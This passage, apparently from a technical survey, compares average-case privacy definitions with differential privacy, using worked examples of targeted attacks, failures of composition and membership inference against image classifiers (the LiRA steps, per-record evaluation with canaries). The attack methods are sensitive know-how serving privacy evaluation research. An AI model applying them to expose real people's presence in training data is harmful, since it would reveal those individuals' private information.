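and the same with the two probabilities exchanged. They cover both the random choice of the half and the mechanism's noise. A mechanism can satisfy PMP for one list or for every possible list.

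Each candidate starts with even odds of being in the data. With δ = 0, no output can move those odds above e^ε or below e^(−ε), so no attacker can be right about any candidate more than 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) of the time, which is 52.5% at ε = 0.1. This holds even if the candidates depend on one another, because the half included in the data is chosen at random.

PMP on every list also limits MIS. In the membership game, the n members and n fresh draws form a list, and the mechanism uses a random half of it. If all records in the population are distinct, PMP with ε therefore implies Δ ≤ tanh(ε/2).

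DP with δ = 0 implies PMP with the same ε. Each dataset that contains x has n neighbours on the list that do not, because any of the n unused candidates can replace x. Each dataset without x has n neighbours that contain it, because x can replace any of the n records. The DP inequality holds for each such pair, and every dataset appears in n pairs. Averaging the inequalities over all the pairs therefore gives the PMP inequality, which says that the average probability of S over the datasets with x is at most e^ε times the average over those without it.

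The converse fails because pairs that satisfy the inequality can make up for pairs that violate it. Lowy and colleagues give an example with six candidates whose records are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mechanism adds up three of them, chosen at random, and publishes the remainder after dividing by 6. The 20 possible datasets split as follows for the candidate with record 0:

| Published remainder | Datasets with the candidate | Datasets without |
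|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |

No remainder is more than twice as likely in one column as in the other, and the same is true for the other five candidates. The mechanism therefore satisfies PMP with ε = ln 2, about 0.69. The best attacker is right 60% of the time, below the 67% ceiling. But the mechanism adds no noise, so it does not satisfy DP for any finite ε. An attacker who knows two of the three records can subtract them and recover the third. For a similar sum of six records out of 12, the PMP parameter is at most ln(40/37), or about 0.08.

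The proof assumes that the candidates' records are all different. If three candidates had a 0 and three had a 1, a published result of 3 would mean that every candidate with a 1 was in the data, and PMP would also fail for every finite ε.

PMP still covers every output set, so an attacker's ignorance of the other records can improve the guarantee much less than it does under MIS. For example, suppose a publisher has a list of 2,000 people, 400 of whom smoke, and releases the number of smokers in a random half with Laplace noise at ε = 1. An attacker's best advantage against a smoker is only about 0.035, because the count varies so much between halves, but the PMP parameter is about 0.81. The ratio that PMP bounds comes close to this limit only when the published number is about 80 or more away from the expected 200, which happens less than once in 10¹⁵ runs. The publisher would have to allow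 a small δ to exclude such outputs.

### How much of the gap comes from the data, and how much from the attacker?

Lowy and colleagues wanted to explain why mechanisms with a large ε resist membership attacks in practice. They simulated the exponential mechanism, which here chooses from a set of random points at distance 1 from the origin and favours those with a small average distance to the records. Computing time grows exponentially with n, so they used n = 6, which means 12 candidate records. They also calculated ε(X), the DP parameter when only datasets made up of those 12 candidates count. With ε(X), the attacker still knows every record except the target. The difference between ε and ε(X) therefore shows how much easier the data are to protect than the worst case, and the difference between ε(X) and the PMP parameter shows the effect of the attacker's uncertainty.

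| | Standard normal data, one dimension, clipped at 10 | Two of 12 records multiplied by 100, five dimensions, clipped at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| ε, for every dataset | 28.5 | about 10 |
| ε(X), for datasets from the list | 5 | 10 |
| PMP parameter | 2.14 | 0.123 |

For the normal data, the easy dataset appears to reduce the parameter by a factor of almost six, and the attacker's uncertainty by another factor of 2.3. Lowy and colleagues call the resulting 2.14 a meaningful guarantee, but it would still let an attacker be right 89% of the time. In the simulation with outliers, the data are close to the worst case, so the whole drop seems to come from the attacker's uncertainty. According to Lowy and colleagues, an attacker who knows that an outlier is in the data can use it to identify others, while one who is unsure about the outlier cannot. With the parameter at 0.123, the attacker is right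 at most 53% of the time.

Both effects are smaller than these figures suggest, because 28.5 and 10 are far above the mechanism's true worst case. The exponential mechanism chooses a point w with probability proportional to

exp(−ε · (average distance from w to the records)/(2 · sensitivity)),

where the sensitivity of the average distance is 51/n for records clipped at 50. The general proof allows for a replacement that moves the score of one point up by this amount and the scores of all others down. In this simulation that cannot happen. Any two of the points are at most 2 apart, so a record's distances to them differ by at most 2, however far out the record is. Replacing a record therefore changes the gap between two points' scores by at most 4/n. A change common to all the points cancels out, so only the gaps matter. The true worst-case loss is then at most

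ε · (4/n)/(2 · 51/n) ≈ 0.039 · ε.

At ε = 10 this is 0.39, so even an attacker who knows every other record, on any dataset, is right at most 60% of the time. The attacker's uncertainty about the other records can therefore explain only the drop from 0.39 to 0.123, a factor of about three, and not the full drop from 10 to 0.123, a factor of about 80. For the normal data, where the sensitivity is 11/n, the same calculation gives at most 5.2 for every dataset, so the drop from 28.5 to about 5 can be explained without assuming an easy dataset. In both simulations, most of the gap arises because a general theorem gives a loose bound.

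The effects are easier to separate in two earlier examples. The low loss for ordinary incomes was due entirely to the data. The attacker's advantage dropped when they could no longer see the other patients' smoking habits, and that drop was due entirely to uncertainty.

Lowy and colleagues also simulated averages of 100 records with normal noise, for which the formula for ε is exact. With two outliers multiplied by 10 and records clipped at 100, they report that ε = 5 corresponds to a PMP parameter of 1. This calculation does not count the attacker's uncertainty about the other 99 records, because it averages only over who takes the target's place. The main weakness is that δ is 0.01, or 1/n, which is far more than a publisher should accept.

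PMP hides only which half of the list the mechanism used. If the list is a diabetes register, anyone who knows that a man is on it already knows his diagnosis. Lowy and colleagues do not advocate PMP as a substitute for DP, partly because each further release may reduce an attacker's uncertainty.

### Bounding the attacker's accuracy

Izzo, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Membership Inference Privacy*, also run the mechanism on a random half of a list but bound the attacker's accuracy directly. A mechanism is η-MIP if, for every record on the list, no attacker is right more than ½ + η of the time. DP with ε and δ = 0 implies

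η = 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) − ½,

which is about ε/4 when ε is small. This is an advantage of tanh(ε/2), about twice the ceiling of tanh(ε/4) on Δ. MIP allows for the worst target, and a mechanism may spend its whole ε on a noisy answer to whether one particular person is in the data. When Δ averages over targets, such a mechanism scores close to 0.

MIP is weaker than PMP because it limits an attacker's accuracy averaged over outputs. Suppose a mechanism uses 1,000 of 2,000 records and, in one run out of 100, publishes one of them at random. Any given member's record appears with probability 0.00001, so η is only 0.000005. PMP fails for every finite ε, because a published record proves that its owner was in the data. Izzo and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest checking outputs for such leaks before release.

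Izzo and colleagues accept a weaker guarantee because it can require less noise. DP noise has to match the sensitivity, which is the largest change that one record can cause. They prove that, for MIP, the noise can instead match σ, the typical spread of the result across random halves of the records. In one version of the theorem, the noise scale is (6.16/η)² · σ. Their example is a mechanism that publishes 1 divided by the sum of the records, on a list where one particular half adds up to almost 0. That half gives an enormous result, and every other half gives a number between 0 and 1. The sensitivity then grows exponentially with the length of the list, while σ stays bounded. For lists of 36 or more records, MIP needs less noise than DP for almost every η they plot.

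The theorem is of no use for an ordinary average. Suppose a list has 1,000 records, half of them 0 and half 1, and a publisher releases the average of a random 500 with η = 0.1. The spread of that average across random choices of 500 is about 0.016, so the formula gives a noise scale of 60 for a number between 0 and 1. DP achieves the same η with ε = 0.41 and a noise scale of 0.005.

In an experiment with 500,000 artificial records of three values each, Izzo and colleagues estimated the covariance matrix, which describes how the values vary together. The MIP version was more accurate than DP training at every η of 0.1 or more. The DP version never got its relative error below 1, but this was due more to the training method than to DP itself. If the values have standard deviations near 1 and the publisher clips them at 5, one record can change the matrix entries by less than 0.001 in total.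 Laplace noise of that scale at ε = 1 would hardly affect the estimate.

### Bounding the whole error curve

Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023), in *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, object that a single accuracy figure does not show how well an attacker does at low false positive rates. Their definition, f-MIP, instead uses a curve f that sets the lowest false negative rate (the share of members the attacker misses) allowed at each false positive rate. The attacker may choose a different false positive rate for each target, as long as these average to the stated rate. A mechanism that satisfies f-DP, which applies the curve to every pair of neighbouring datasets, also satisfies f-MIP with the same curve.

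Leemann and colleagues give several reasons for relaxing DP. Experiments have shown that attackers can tell neighbouring datasets apart as well as the theory allows, so a better algorithm cannot reduce the noise much further unless the assumptions change. Under DP, the attacker can also construct the whole dataset, such as an empty one to compare with one containing only the number 1,000,000. But in finance and health care, records usually come from real events, and few people can insert false ones. Many attackers also see only a model's predictions, although f-MIP still gives them the full model.

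They also argue that a publisher may want to protect only typical records, and borrow the example of a dog photo in a training set of car pictures. Leaving the dog photo unprotected may be harmless, but the equivalent in a hospital's data is the record of a patient with a rare disease.

The benefit of f-MIP is that ordinary training can satisfy it without added noise. Leemann and colleagues analyse stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, each based on the average correction (the gradient) computed from a batch of records. For large batches, the attacker's task resembles telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and centres μ apart. Without added noise, μ for a single step grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters divided by the batch size. The analysis assumes an upper limit on how unusual a target's gradient can be, since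 an extreme enough gradient could visibly shift the average.

Researchers tested f-MIP on an image classifier trained on one set of pictures, retraining only its last layer, with 650 parameters, on another. For any μ above 0.86, f-MIP required no noise, so the model kept its full accuracy. At μ = 0.86, an attacker could guess membership correctly 67% of the time and identify 7% of members at a false positive rate of 1%.

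According to Leemann and colleagues, bounding the whole curve also protects the most vulnerable individuals, but this protection is weak because f-MIP averages over targets. Suppose one person in 10,000 is of an exposed type and everyone else is completely safe. The curve for μ = 0.86 then permits an attack that identifies every member of that type and wrongly flags as members only about 2% of the type's non-members. This attack is within the bound because, across the whole population, it has a true positive rate of 0.01% at a false positive rate of about two in a million.

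## What goes wrong when the guarantee itself is an average?

A statistician who treats incomes as draws from a bell curve is making an assumption about how the data arose. When a privacy definition uses a distribution, it also assumes that the attacker knows little beyond that distribution. Steinke and Ullman argue in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* that these two kinds of assumption fail in different ways. A later study can correct an estimate that relied on a wrong assumption about incomes, but if the publisher is wrong about the attacker, the secret that gets out can't be made private again.

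In one example, an employer learns that two of its employees have expensive medical conditions. In a large firm, this alone does not identify them. But the employer can work out who they are if the healthy employees later mention that they are well, and it can infer that Ann is ill if it finds out that the number was one before she joined. The assumption that the employer could not tell who was ill may have been reasonable on the day of the release, but it later became false. Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees*, add that the information that breaks such an assumption may come from a dataset not yet published.

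A model of the data that is accurate enough for statistics can also be too crude to protect privacy. Steinke and Ullman imagine measurements from two testing centres, where one rounds to whole numbers and the other keeps two decimal places. A normal distribution still fits well, and the rounding barely affects the estimated mean. Suppose that 99 of 100 people went to the first centre and the published mean is 71.2437. The mean of 100 whole numbers has at most two decimal places, so the final digits 37 show that somebody went to the second centre and had a reading ending in .37. If Ann is the only candidate who lives near that centre, an attacker can conclude that she was in the data.

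### One billionaire

An averaged definition lets a publisher scale the noise to how much a typical person changes the result. Suppose the publisher models employees' wealth as normally distributed with a standard deviation of 200,000 dollars. Two random employees then differ by about 226,000 dollars on average, so replacing one with the other changes the mean wealth of 100 employees by about 2,300 dollars, and noise of roughly that size seems sufficient.

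Steinke and Ullman apply this to the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees who have tested positive for COVID-19. If the answer is over 1 billion dollars, the group owns more than 100 billion dollars in total, and the obvious explanation is that it includes Jeff Bezos. Noise of 2,300 dollars is too small to hide this. They admit that the example is contrived, since nobody should average such skewed data, but a publisher who notices the mistake after releasing the average cannot undo it by publishing the median instead.

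A publisher who is confident that the sample contains no billionaires can use that belief more safely by capping every fortune at, say, 10 million dollars. If the belief is right, the cap changes nothing. If it is wrong and Bezos is in the sample, his fortune counts as 10 million and moves the average by at most 100,000 dollars. DP at ε = 1 requires Laplace noise of that scale, so with the noise added, the mistake makes the average less accurate but does not compromise his privacy.

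### A question aimed at one person

The billionaire is a problem because he does not fit the model. Steinke and Ullman's second example is more worrying because the problem arises even when the data match the model exactly.

A dataset holds 100 people. Each has 10,000 known features and one secret label, all coded +1 or −1, and every value is an independent fair coin toss. An analyst chooses a weight for each feature, and the mechanism publishes

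q = sum over people of label · (w₁ · feature₁ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀ · feature₁₀₀₀₀).

The question is natural because q is closely related to how well a linear formula with these weights predicts the label. If each weight is +1 or −1, a random person contributes a sum of 10,000 random signs, which has a standard deviation of 100. Replacing one random person with another therefore changes q by about 100, so a publisher who relies on the average case adds about that much noise.

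Now suppose that an attacker knows Ann's features but not her label, and sets the weights equal to her features. Every product in Ann's bracket is +1, so she contributes 10,000 times her label. Everyone else still contributes random signs:

| Part of the published number | Size |
|---|---|
| Ann | +10,000 or −10,000, depending on her label |
| The other 99 people together | About 1,000, in either direction |
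| Noise fitted to the average change | About 100 |
| Noise fitted to the largest possible change, at ε = 1 | About 20,000 |

With the smaller noise, the sign of the published number reveals Ann's label, with about a 1 in 10²³ chance of error. One person can cause a change of at most 20,000, by switching a contribution from +10,000 to −10,000. With Laplace noise of scale 20,000, the attacker guesses the label correctly about 70% of the time, below the 73% that ε = 1 permits. At ε = 0.1, the attacker's accuracy drops to 52%.

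Averaged membership metrics miss this attack. For any fixed weights, a random target shifts q by about 80, while the other people's contributions vary by about 1,000. Even with no noise, Δ is therefore only 0.03 and the MIS is 0.97. These scores are correct for a target drawn at random, but the attacker chose the weights with Ann in mind.

The attacker does not need Ann's exact features either. If a relative's genome matches hers at 75% of the positions, using it as the weights still gives a signal of 5,000, five times the spread of the other contributions. Steinke and Ullman point out that with more general questions, a similar attack needs only about as many features as the logarithm of the number of people. For example, 20 yes/no features have about a million combinations, and someone could ask how many people have exactly Ann's combination and a positive label. Replacing one random person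 with another changes that count about once in a million times, so the average-case noise would be close to zero, and the answer would reveal Ann's label unless one of the other 99 people happened to match her.

A publisher could refuse to let outsiders choose the weights. Steinke and Ullman warn that this takes great care, because the publisher's own software may compute weights that depend on earlier results from the same data.

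### Two harmless releases

Suppose each person in a group holds a secret bit set by an independent fair coin toss. A publisher announces whether the total is odd. This gives an attacker no information about Ann's bit, because the other bits make an odd total equally likely whether hers is 0 or 1. Next month the publisher announces whether the total without Ann is odd. This announcement alone cannot reveal her bit either, because her bit is not used to compute it. But if the two announcements differ, Ann's bit is 1, and if they agree, it is 0.

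Alone, each announcement has perfect scores of Δ = 0 and MIS = 1 in any group of three or more. Neither announcement satisfies DP, because changing one person's bit can flip the answer with certainty. To satisfy DP with ε = 1, a publisher could report each answer truthfully with probability 73% and reverse it otherwise. An attacker who combined the two reports would then get Ann's bit right 61% of the time. The same weakness affects ordinary counts. In *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, also from 2020, Steinke and Ullman describe an employer who sees that the number of employees with claims for some condition rose from 416 yesterday to 417 today, with one new employee in between.

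Li, Qardaji and Su (2011), in *On Sampling, Anonymization, and Differential Privacy*, argue that the problem is general. A definition that relies on the attacker's uncertainty requires at least one yes/no fact about the data that the attacker doesn't know. One algorithm can publish a secret encrypted with that fact as the key, and another can publish the fact itself. Each algorithm satisfies the definition, but their outputs together reveal the secret. Li and colleagues conclude that such definitions are unsuitable for systems that answer many questions, but may be acceptable for a dataset that its owner publishes only once.

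Even a single mechanism can fail if it runs twice. *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2026) studies definitions that compare an attacker's beliefs before and after a release. One of the paper's mechanisms takes a fair random bit from each of an odd number of people and tosses a coin. On heads, it publishes whether each other person's bit differs from the first person's. On tails, it publishes whether the sum of the bits is odd.

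Take three people with bits 1, 0 and 1. On heads, the output is "different, same", which fits both 1, 0, 1 and its mirror image 0, 1, 0. Each person's bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the mechanism has no leakage by these definitions. On tails, the output is "even", which fits 1, 0, 1 but not 0, 1, 0. An attacker who has seen both kinds of output therefore knows the whole dataset. This takes three runs on average and can happen after two. Even a single heads output is dangerous in practice, because anyone who learns one person's bit from another source can work out the others.

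### When one answer unlocks the next

The order of releases matters too. In another example from *Why Privacy Needs Composition*, each person's data is again a random sign. A "vault" mechanism takes a list of guesses, one for each person's sign. It publishes the entire dataset if the guesses match the data well enough, and nothing otherwise.

With 10,000 people and a threshold of 55% correct guesses, a blind guesser has about a 10⁻²³ chance of opening the vault. The vault is therefore almost perfectly private on average against any list of guesses fixed in advance. But suppose the publisher has already released everyone's sign by randomised response, with each answer correct 60% of the time. That release satisfies DP with ε = 0.41. An attacker who submits the published answers as guesses gets about 60% right, so the vault opens almost every time.

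One of the two releases was differentially private, so using DP for some releases does not protect the ones that rely on an average. The data were uniformly random at the start, but no longer uniform to someone who had seen the first output. The same example shows a limit of random DP's composition rule. The ε and γ values add up when the publisher fixes all the releases in advance, since the chance of drawing a dataset on which any guarantee fails is at most the sum of the separate chances. But an attacker who uses one answer to choose the next question can make such a failure more likely.

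A privacy measure can also fail to protect people even if its losses add up over releases. Blanc and colleagues construct one that counts an algorithm as private even though it publishes the first half of its dataset, so their axioms require losses to grow more slowly. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) warns that replacing the ratio in DP with a total variation distance "fails completely to protect privacy". For example, a mechanism that publishes one random person's record from a dataset of n people has a distance of only 1/n, but running it enough times exposes almost everyone.

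### Conditions that restore composition

Averaged guarantees can hold across several releases under extra conditions. Bassily and colleagues prove that two releases, A and B, compose under coupled-worlds privacy, the framework behind distributional DP, if A remains private against an attacker who has already seen B, and B remains private given A's simulated output. The two parities do not meet this condition. The requirement is sensible, but it means the publisher must analyse every new release together with all earlier ones, including those from other organisations. DP avoids this because its inequality holds for every dataset, however likely or unlikely earlier outputs have made it.

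Damien Desfontaines's doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, measures how much one output changes the privacy loss of the next. If that change is bounded, the losses add up with a correction, which is zero for releases that use independent parts of the data. This result suits daily counts of a website feature's users if one day's use does little to predict the next day's, and it becomes weaker as people's habits become more regular.

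Breutigam and Reischuk (2026), in *Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy*, create the independence by splitting a fixed database at random and answering each question from a different part. Each person therefore affects only one answer, and the attacker does not know which. Earlier rules required much of the database to change between questions. They give scenarios in which their mechanism permits many more questions than DP for the same privacy parameters and loss of accuracy.

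Using a smaller sample for each answer makes the answers less accurate. Suppose a publisher has records on 10,000 people and ten yes/no questions. If each answer uses 1,000 people, a share near 50% has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, against 0.5 points with everyone. Under DP with a total ε of 1, every answer can use all 10,000 people, and the noise raises the error only to about 0.52 points. For simple questions like these, DP is more accurate and also protects against an attacker who knows the other 9,999 records. The comparison becomes less favourable to DP as ε shrinks or the number of questions grows. If the ε values of the answers are added up, the noise grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the sampling error grows only with its square root.

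Bai and colleagues study what any such repair must involve in Pufferfish, a framework in which the publisher lists the secrets to protect and the distributions that an attacker might believe in. An output may then change the odds between two secrets by a factor of at most e^ε. Adding more plausible distributions to the list does not prevent this guarantee from collapsing over repeated runs. They describe a mechanism that has a finite ε for a range of similar beliefs but still reveals the secret after three runs on average.

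They then prove that for the losses to add up, the mechanism must satisfy an extra inequality for each dataset in which one secret holds. The inequality limits how much more likely any output can be on that dataset than on a weighted combination of datasets in which the other secret holds. If the guarantee must also survive post-processing, the combination reduces to one dataset, and the inequality has the same form as in DP. The result covers pure ε guarantees and finite sets of datasets. Unlike Blanc and colleagues' theorem, it allows for correlated records. A publisher can still use Pufferfish to describe, for example, what an attacker learns about infectious disease in a family, but the safe way to build the mechanism is to start with a differentially private one and calculate what it implies for the family.

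### What the worst case costs

The first argument for average-case guarantees is accuracy. Bassily and colleagues imagine Facebook publishing the exact average income of its users. This violates DP, but an attacker could exploit the release only with implausibly precise knowledge of millions of other people. Bassily and colleagues also want to assess releases that already exist or that the law requires, and that were not designed for DP. A definition that can only reject those releases is of little help in assessing them.

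The Facebook example is a weaker argument for changing the definition. With 100 million users and incomes capped at 1 million dollars, one person can move the average by at most one cent, so DP with ε = 1 needs noise of about one cent. The noise does reduce accuracy substantially for small datasets and demanding questions. For the weighted correlation among 100 people, an honest analyst with arbitrary weights would expect an answer of around 1,000, so noise of 20,000 makes it worthless. With a million people, the answer would typically vary by 100,000, and the same noise would be small in comparison.

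An attacker who knows everyone else's record may also not exist. Lowy and colleagues say that the worst-case guarantee "may be overkill" and that companies often deploy DP with ε of 7 or more. At ε = 7, the theoretical limit on an attacker's accuracy is 99.9%. They use PMP to interpret such values, not to replace DP. A practitioner would run a differentially private mechanism and choose ε so that the PMP parameter for their population is low, for example 0.1.

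This use of an average is safer than relying on it alone, because some protection remains if the attacker knows more than assumed. How much depends on ε, and at ε = 7 it is almost none. Desfontaines suggests a stronger version for counts, in which the publisher relies on the attacker's uncertainty but also adds a little noise in case the attacker knows more than expected. Laplace noise of scale 2 keeps ε at or below 0.5 however many records the attacker knows, so even the best-informed attacker is right at most 62% of the time. Against an attacker who knows few of the records, the uncertainty gives much better protection than that.

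### Worst-case privacy with average-case accuracy

Steinke and Ullman propose moving the assumption about the data's distribution from the privacy guarantee to the accuracy guarantee. The mechanism must satisfy DP on every dataset, and the publisher proves that the mechanism's answers are accurate if the data follow the model. For example, a publisher can use this approach to estimate the mean of a normal distribution, whose values have no upper or lower limit.

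Suppose that 1,000 people's values come from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and all the publisher knows about its mean is that it lies between −1,000 and 1,000. Capping the values at those limits and adding noise at ε = 1 gives a typical error of 2.8, which is useless. The publisher can do much better by spending the budget in two steps:

1. Divide the range into 1,000 intervals of width 2 and count the people in each. Replacing one person changes two counts by 1, so Laplace noise of scale 4 gives ε = 0.5. Under the model, the fullest interval holds at least about 470 people, far more than the noise could produce in an empty one. Its midpoint therefore lies within about 1 of the true mean.
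2. Cap every value at 5 above or below that midpoint and publish the average. One person can now move it by at most 0.01, so Laplace noise of scale 0.02 gives ε = 0.5.

The typical size of the noise is 0.028, a hundred times smaller than before and slightly below the exact average's own sampling error of 0.032. The privacy losses add up to ε = 1 for every dataset, including one that contains a billionaire. If the model is wrong and the values form two clusters around 0 and 500, the first step finds only one cluster and the answer misses the true average by hundreds, but ε is still 1.

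For that reason, Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues call clipping "vastly preferable" to an average-case definition for normal data. They add that a publisher can privately test whether a dataset is typical and abort if it is not. They also object on ethical grounds to protecting only typical people, since outliers then get less privacy than everyone else.

Recent work extends the approach to harder problems. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) compares the two situations for data with many dimensions. Without any assumption about the distribution, the noise must grow with the size of the region where the data might lie. For large regions, this is much worse than what is possible when the data are normally distributed. *Tight Bounds for Gaussian Mean Estimation under Personalized Differential Privacy* (2026) covers the case where each person chooses an ε. The estimator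 must then account for both these choices and the values themselves, because an unbounded distribution allows some people to contribute far more than others.

Steinke and Steinke (2025), in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*, drop even the requirement to understand the calculation. The publisher has a program that gives a good answer on most random samples, but nobody knows how sensitive it is to one person. Suppose it answers yes or no and there are 1,600 people:

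1. Split the people into 16 groups of 100 and run the program on every pair of groups, which makes 120 runs on 200 people each.
2. Find the smallest number of groups whose removal would leave only "no" answers. If every run said "no", this number is 0, and if every run said "yes", it is 15.
3. Add noise to the number and publish "yes" if the result is above 7.5.

Each person belongs to one group, so replacing one person changes the number by at most 1, however erratic the program is. Laplace noise of scale 1 therefore gives ε = 1 on every dataset. If all the runs agree, the noise reverses the answer about once in 3,600 cases. The accuracy, but not the privacy guarantee, depends on the people being independent draws from one population and on the program usually working on such samples.

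The older method of running the program on separate groups and combining the answers would leave only about 100 people per run. Steinke and Steinke prove that using the data better requires many more runs. At the extreme of their trade-off, losing only 14 people's worth of data would require about 10³⁴ runs here. Finding the smallest number of groups can also be slow in large cases.

Ghazi, Kumar and colleagues suggest that anyone proposing a new definition should prove that it permits accuracy no differentially private algorithm can match. The mean of normal data fails this test, because clipping does nearly as well. The weighted correlation among 100 people doesn't justify a new definition either, even though DP makes the answer useless, because the inaccuracy protects Ann. Any mechanism that answers within 5,000 for every choice of weights reveals her label to someone who knows her features,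 so a definition that permitted such accuracy would also permit the attack.

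## Do average attack scores hide the most exposed records?

The attacker who exposed Ann could choose the question, but outsiders usually can't when a company publishes a model trained on ordinary data. An average over random targets may therefore seem a fair summary of the risk. Nobody can calculate Δ for a neural network, because the distribution of its outputs is unknown, so researchers attack trained models and report how often the attacks succeed. The score depends on how strong the attack is and on what the researchers average over.

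### How a likelihood-ratio attack works

Yeom and colleagues' simple test answers "in" if the model's error on the target is small. But a clear photo of a ship has a small error in any good image classifier, whether or not the classifier trained on it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, introduced the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which judges each target by its own standard:

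1. Draw many training sets from the same population as the real one, with the target in half of them, and train a "shadow" model on each.
2. For each shadow model, take the probability p that it gives to the target's label, and convert it to ln(p/(1 − p)). The converted values roughly follow a bell curve, which p itself does not.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the values from models that trained on the target, and another to the values from models that did not.
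4. Query the published model about the target, and divide the density of its value under the first curve by the density under the second.
5. Answer "in" if this ratio exceeds a threshold.

The ratio in step 4 comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which shows that setting a threshold on the likelihood ratio catches the most members possible at a given false positive rate. LiRA applies the lemma to a single number from the model, so stronger attacks may exist.

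Two invented photos show what the comparison adds. Suppose the converted values have a standard deviation of 1 in every case:

| Photo | Typical p if the model did not train on it | Typical p if it did | p in the published model | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear picture of a ship, labelled "ship" | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.3 |
| A group of people, labelled "truck" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 | about 400,000 |

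The simple test is more likely to call the ship a member, because the model is more confident about it. But the ratio for the ship is close to 1, so the attacker has learned almost nothing. A model would almost never call a group of people a truck unless it had trained on that picture with that label. The figure of 400,000 is imprecise because it depends on the extreme tail of a fitted curve, but it is clearly far above 1.

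### Why accuracy was the wrong score

Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical membership-inference attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of people and guesses at random about everyone else. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have an accuracy of 50.05%, although B is useless and A reveals with certainty whether the people in that 0.1% were in the training data.

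The simple error test had a similar problem on real data. The team trained a classifier on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photos in ten classes, and kept the other half as non-members. The test was 60% accurate overall. Among the 1% of photos with the smallest errors, which should be the most likely members, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the largest errors, it was right every time, because all of them were non-members. The test succeeded by identifying records that were not in the training data, which rarely harms anyone.

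Carlini and colleagues therefore proposed fixing the false positive rate at a low value, such as 0.1%, and reporting the true positive rate there. This changes the order of the attacks. Their results for CIFAR-10, now five years old, were:

| Attack | Accuracy | TPR at an FPR of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| One error threshold for all photos | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Separate error threshold for each photo | 56.3% | 1.7% |
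| Attack that guesses only about the 10% most unusual photos | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA, with 256 shadow models | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack with the lowest accuracy was the second best at identifying members. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA's true positive rate was 27.6% on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, and 1.4% on a small language model trained on Wikipedia sentences. If one candidate in ten is a member and LiRA has a true positive rate of 8.4% at the same false positive rate, 90% of the records it identifies as members were in the training data.

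### One record at a time

The new score still pools all the records. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with a "name and shame" program, which publishes 1 if one particular person is in the dataset and 0 otherwise. With 25,000 members, exposing one of them raises the true positive rate by only 0.004 percentage points. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the program's true positive rate is 0.104%, about 80 times lower than that of the undefended classifier that LiRA attacked. Adding more people whom the program ignores would lower this rate further without protecting the person it exposes.

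To measure how uneven the exposure is in real data, the researchers used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10's training photos, so each photo was in the training data of about 10,000 models and absent from the rest. For each photo separately, they set the threshold so that the attack wrongly called it a member in at most 0.1% of the models that had not trained on it, then counted how often the attack correctly called it a member in the models that had. The rate was 99.9% for the most exposed photo, compared with 4% in the usual evaluation, which pools all photos.

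The most exposed photos were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird sitting on a car) or unusual (a ship on land). This fits the earlier calculations for outliers in an average, although here no formula identifies the outliers in advance.

The 99.9% figure applies to a very well-informed attacker. The team needed thousands of models to place the threshold for a single photo so exactly. An attacker with 64 shadow models would have to trust that the fitted bell curves are accurate that far into the tails.

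Few publishers can train 20,000 models. Testing the 500 most exposed photos together takes less computation but gives a rate of only 63%, because exposure drops steeply after the first few. Aerni and colleagues instead give 500 photos random wrong labels, which makes them as exposed as the worst real records. They then train 64 models, each on about half of these artificial records, called canaries. Of the resulting 32,000 guesses, about 16,000 concern non-members, so a false positive rate of 0.1% allows about 16 errors, enough to estimate the rate. The result closely matches that of the single most exposed photo.

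The wrong labels have to be random, so that the model cannot learn one from the others and has to memorise each one. If a model trains on hundreds of pictures of ships on land, it learns that ships can be on land, and none of those pictures is unusual any more.

### Defences that protected only the average

Aerni and colleagues used this method on five defences meant to protect privacy without a mathematical guarantee. They tuned each to classify at least 88% of test photos correctly. With attacks adapted to each defence, the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1% was between two and more than fifty times as high on the most exposed records as on random photos.

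Data-free distillation gave the most surprising result. This defence trains a first model on the private photos, generates artificial images from it, and trains the published model only on those images. It looked like one of the most private defences on random photos, but on mislabelled photos the attack's true positive rate was 72.2%, the second-worst result of the five. Some of the wrong labels evidently reached the published model through the artificial images.

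Another defence, SELENA, trains several "teacher" models on overlapping parts of the data. The published model then learns to imitate, for each photo, only the teachers that did not train on it. SELENA's inventors proved that querying the model only on a given photo reveals nothing about that photo's membership, but the proof does not cover queries on other photos. Suppose a mislabelled photo has a near-duplicate with the right label. Teachers that trained on the mislabelled photo will give the duplicate the wrong label, and the published model will learn that label from them. The true positive rate was about 7% for ordinary photos, 13.8% for mislabelled ones and 52.7% for mislabelled ones whose duplicates might also be in the data. The last figure is close to 50% because the duplicate was present only half the time. SELENA's inventors thought such pairs unlikely in practice, but Aerni and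 colleagues found some in CIFAR-10.

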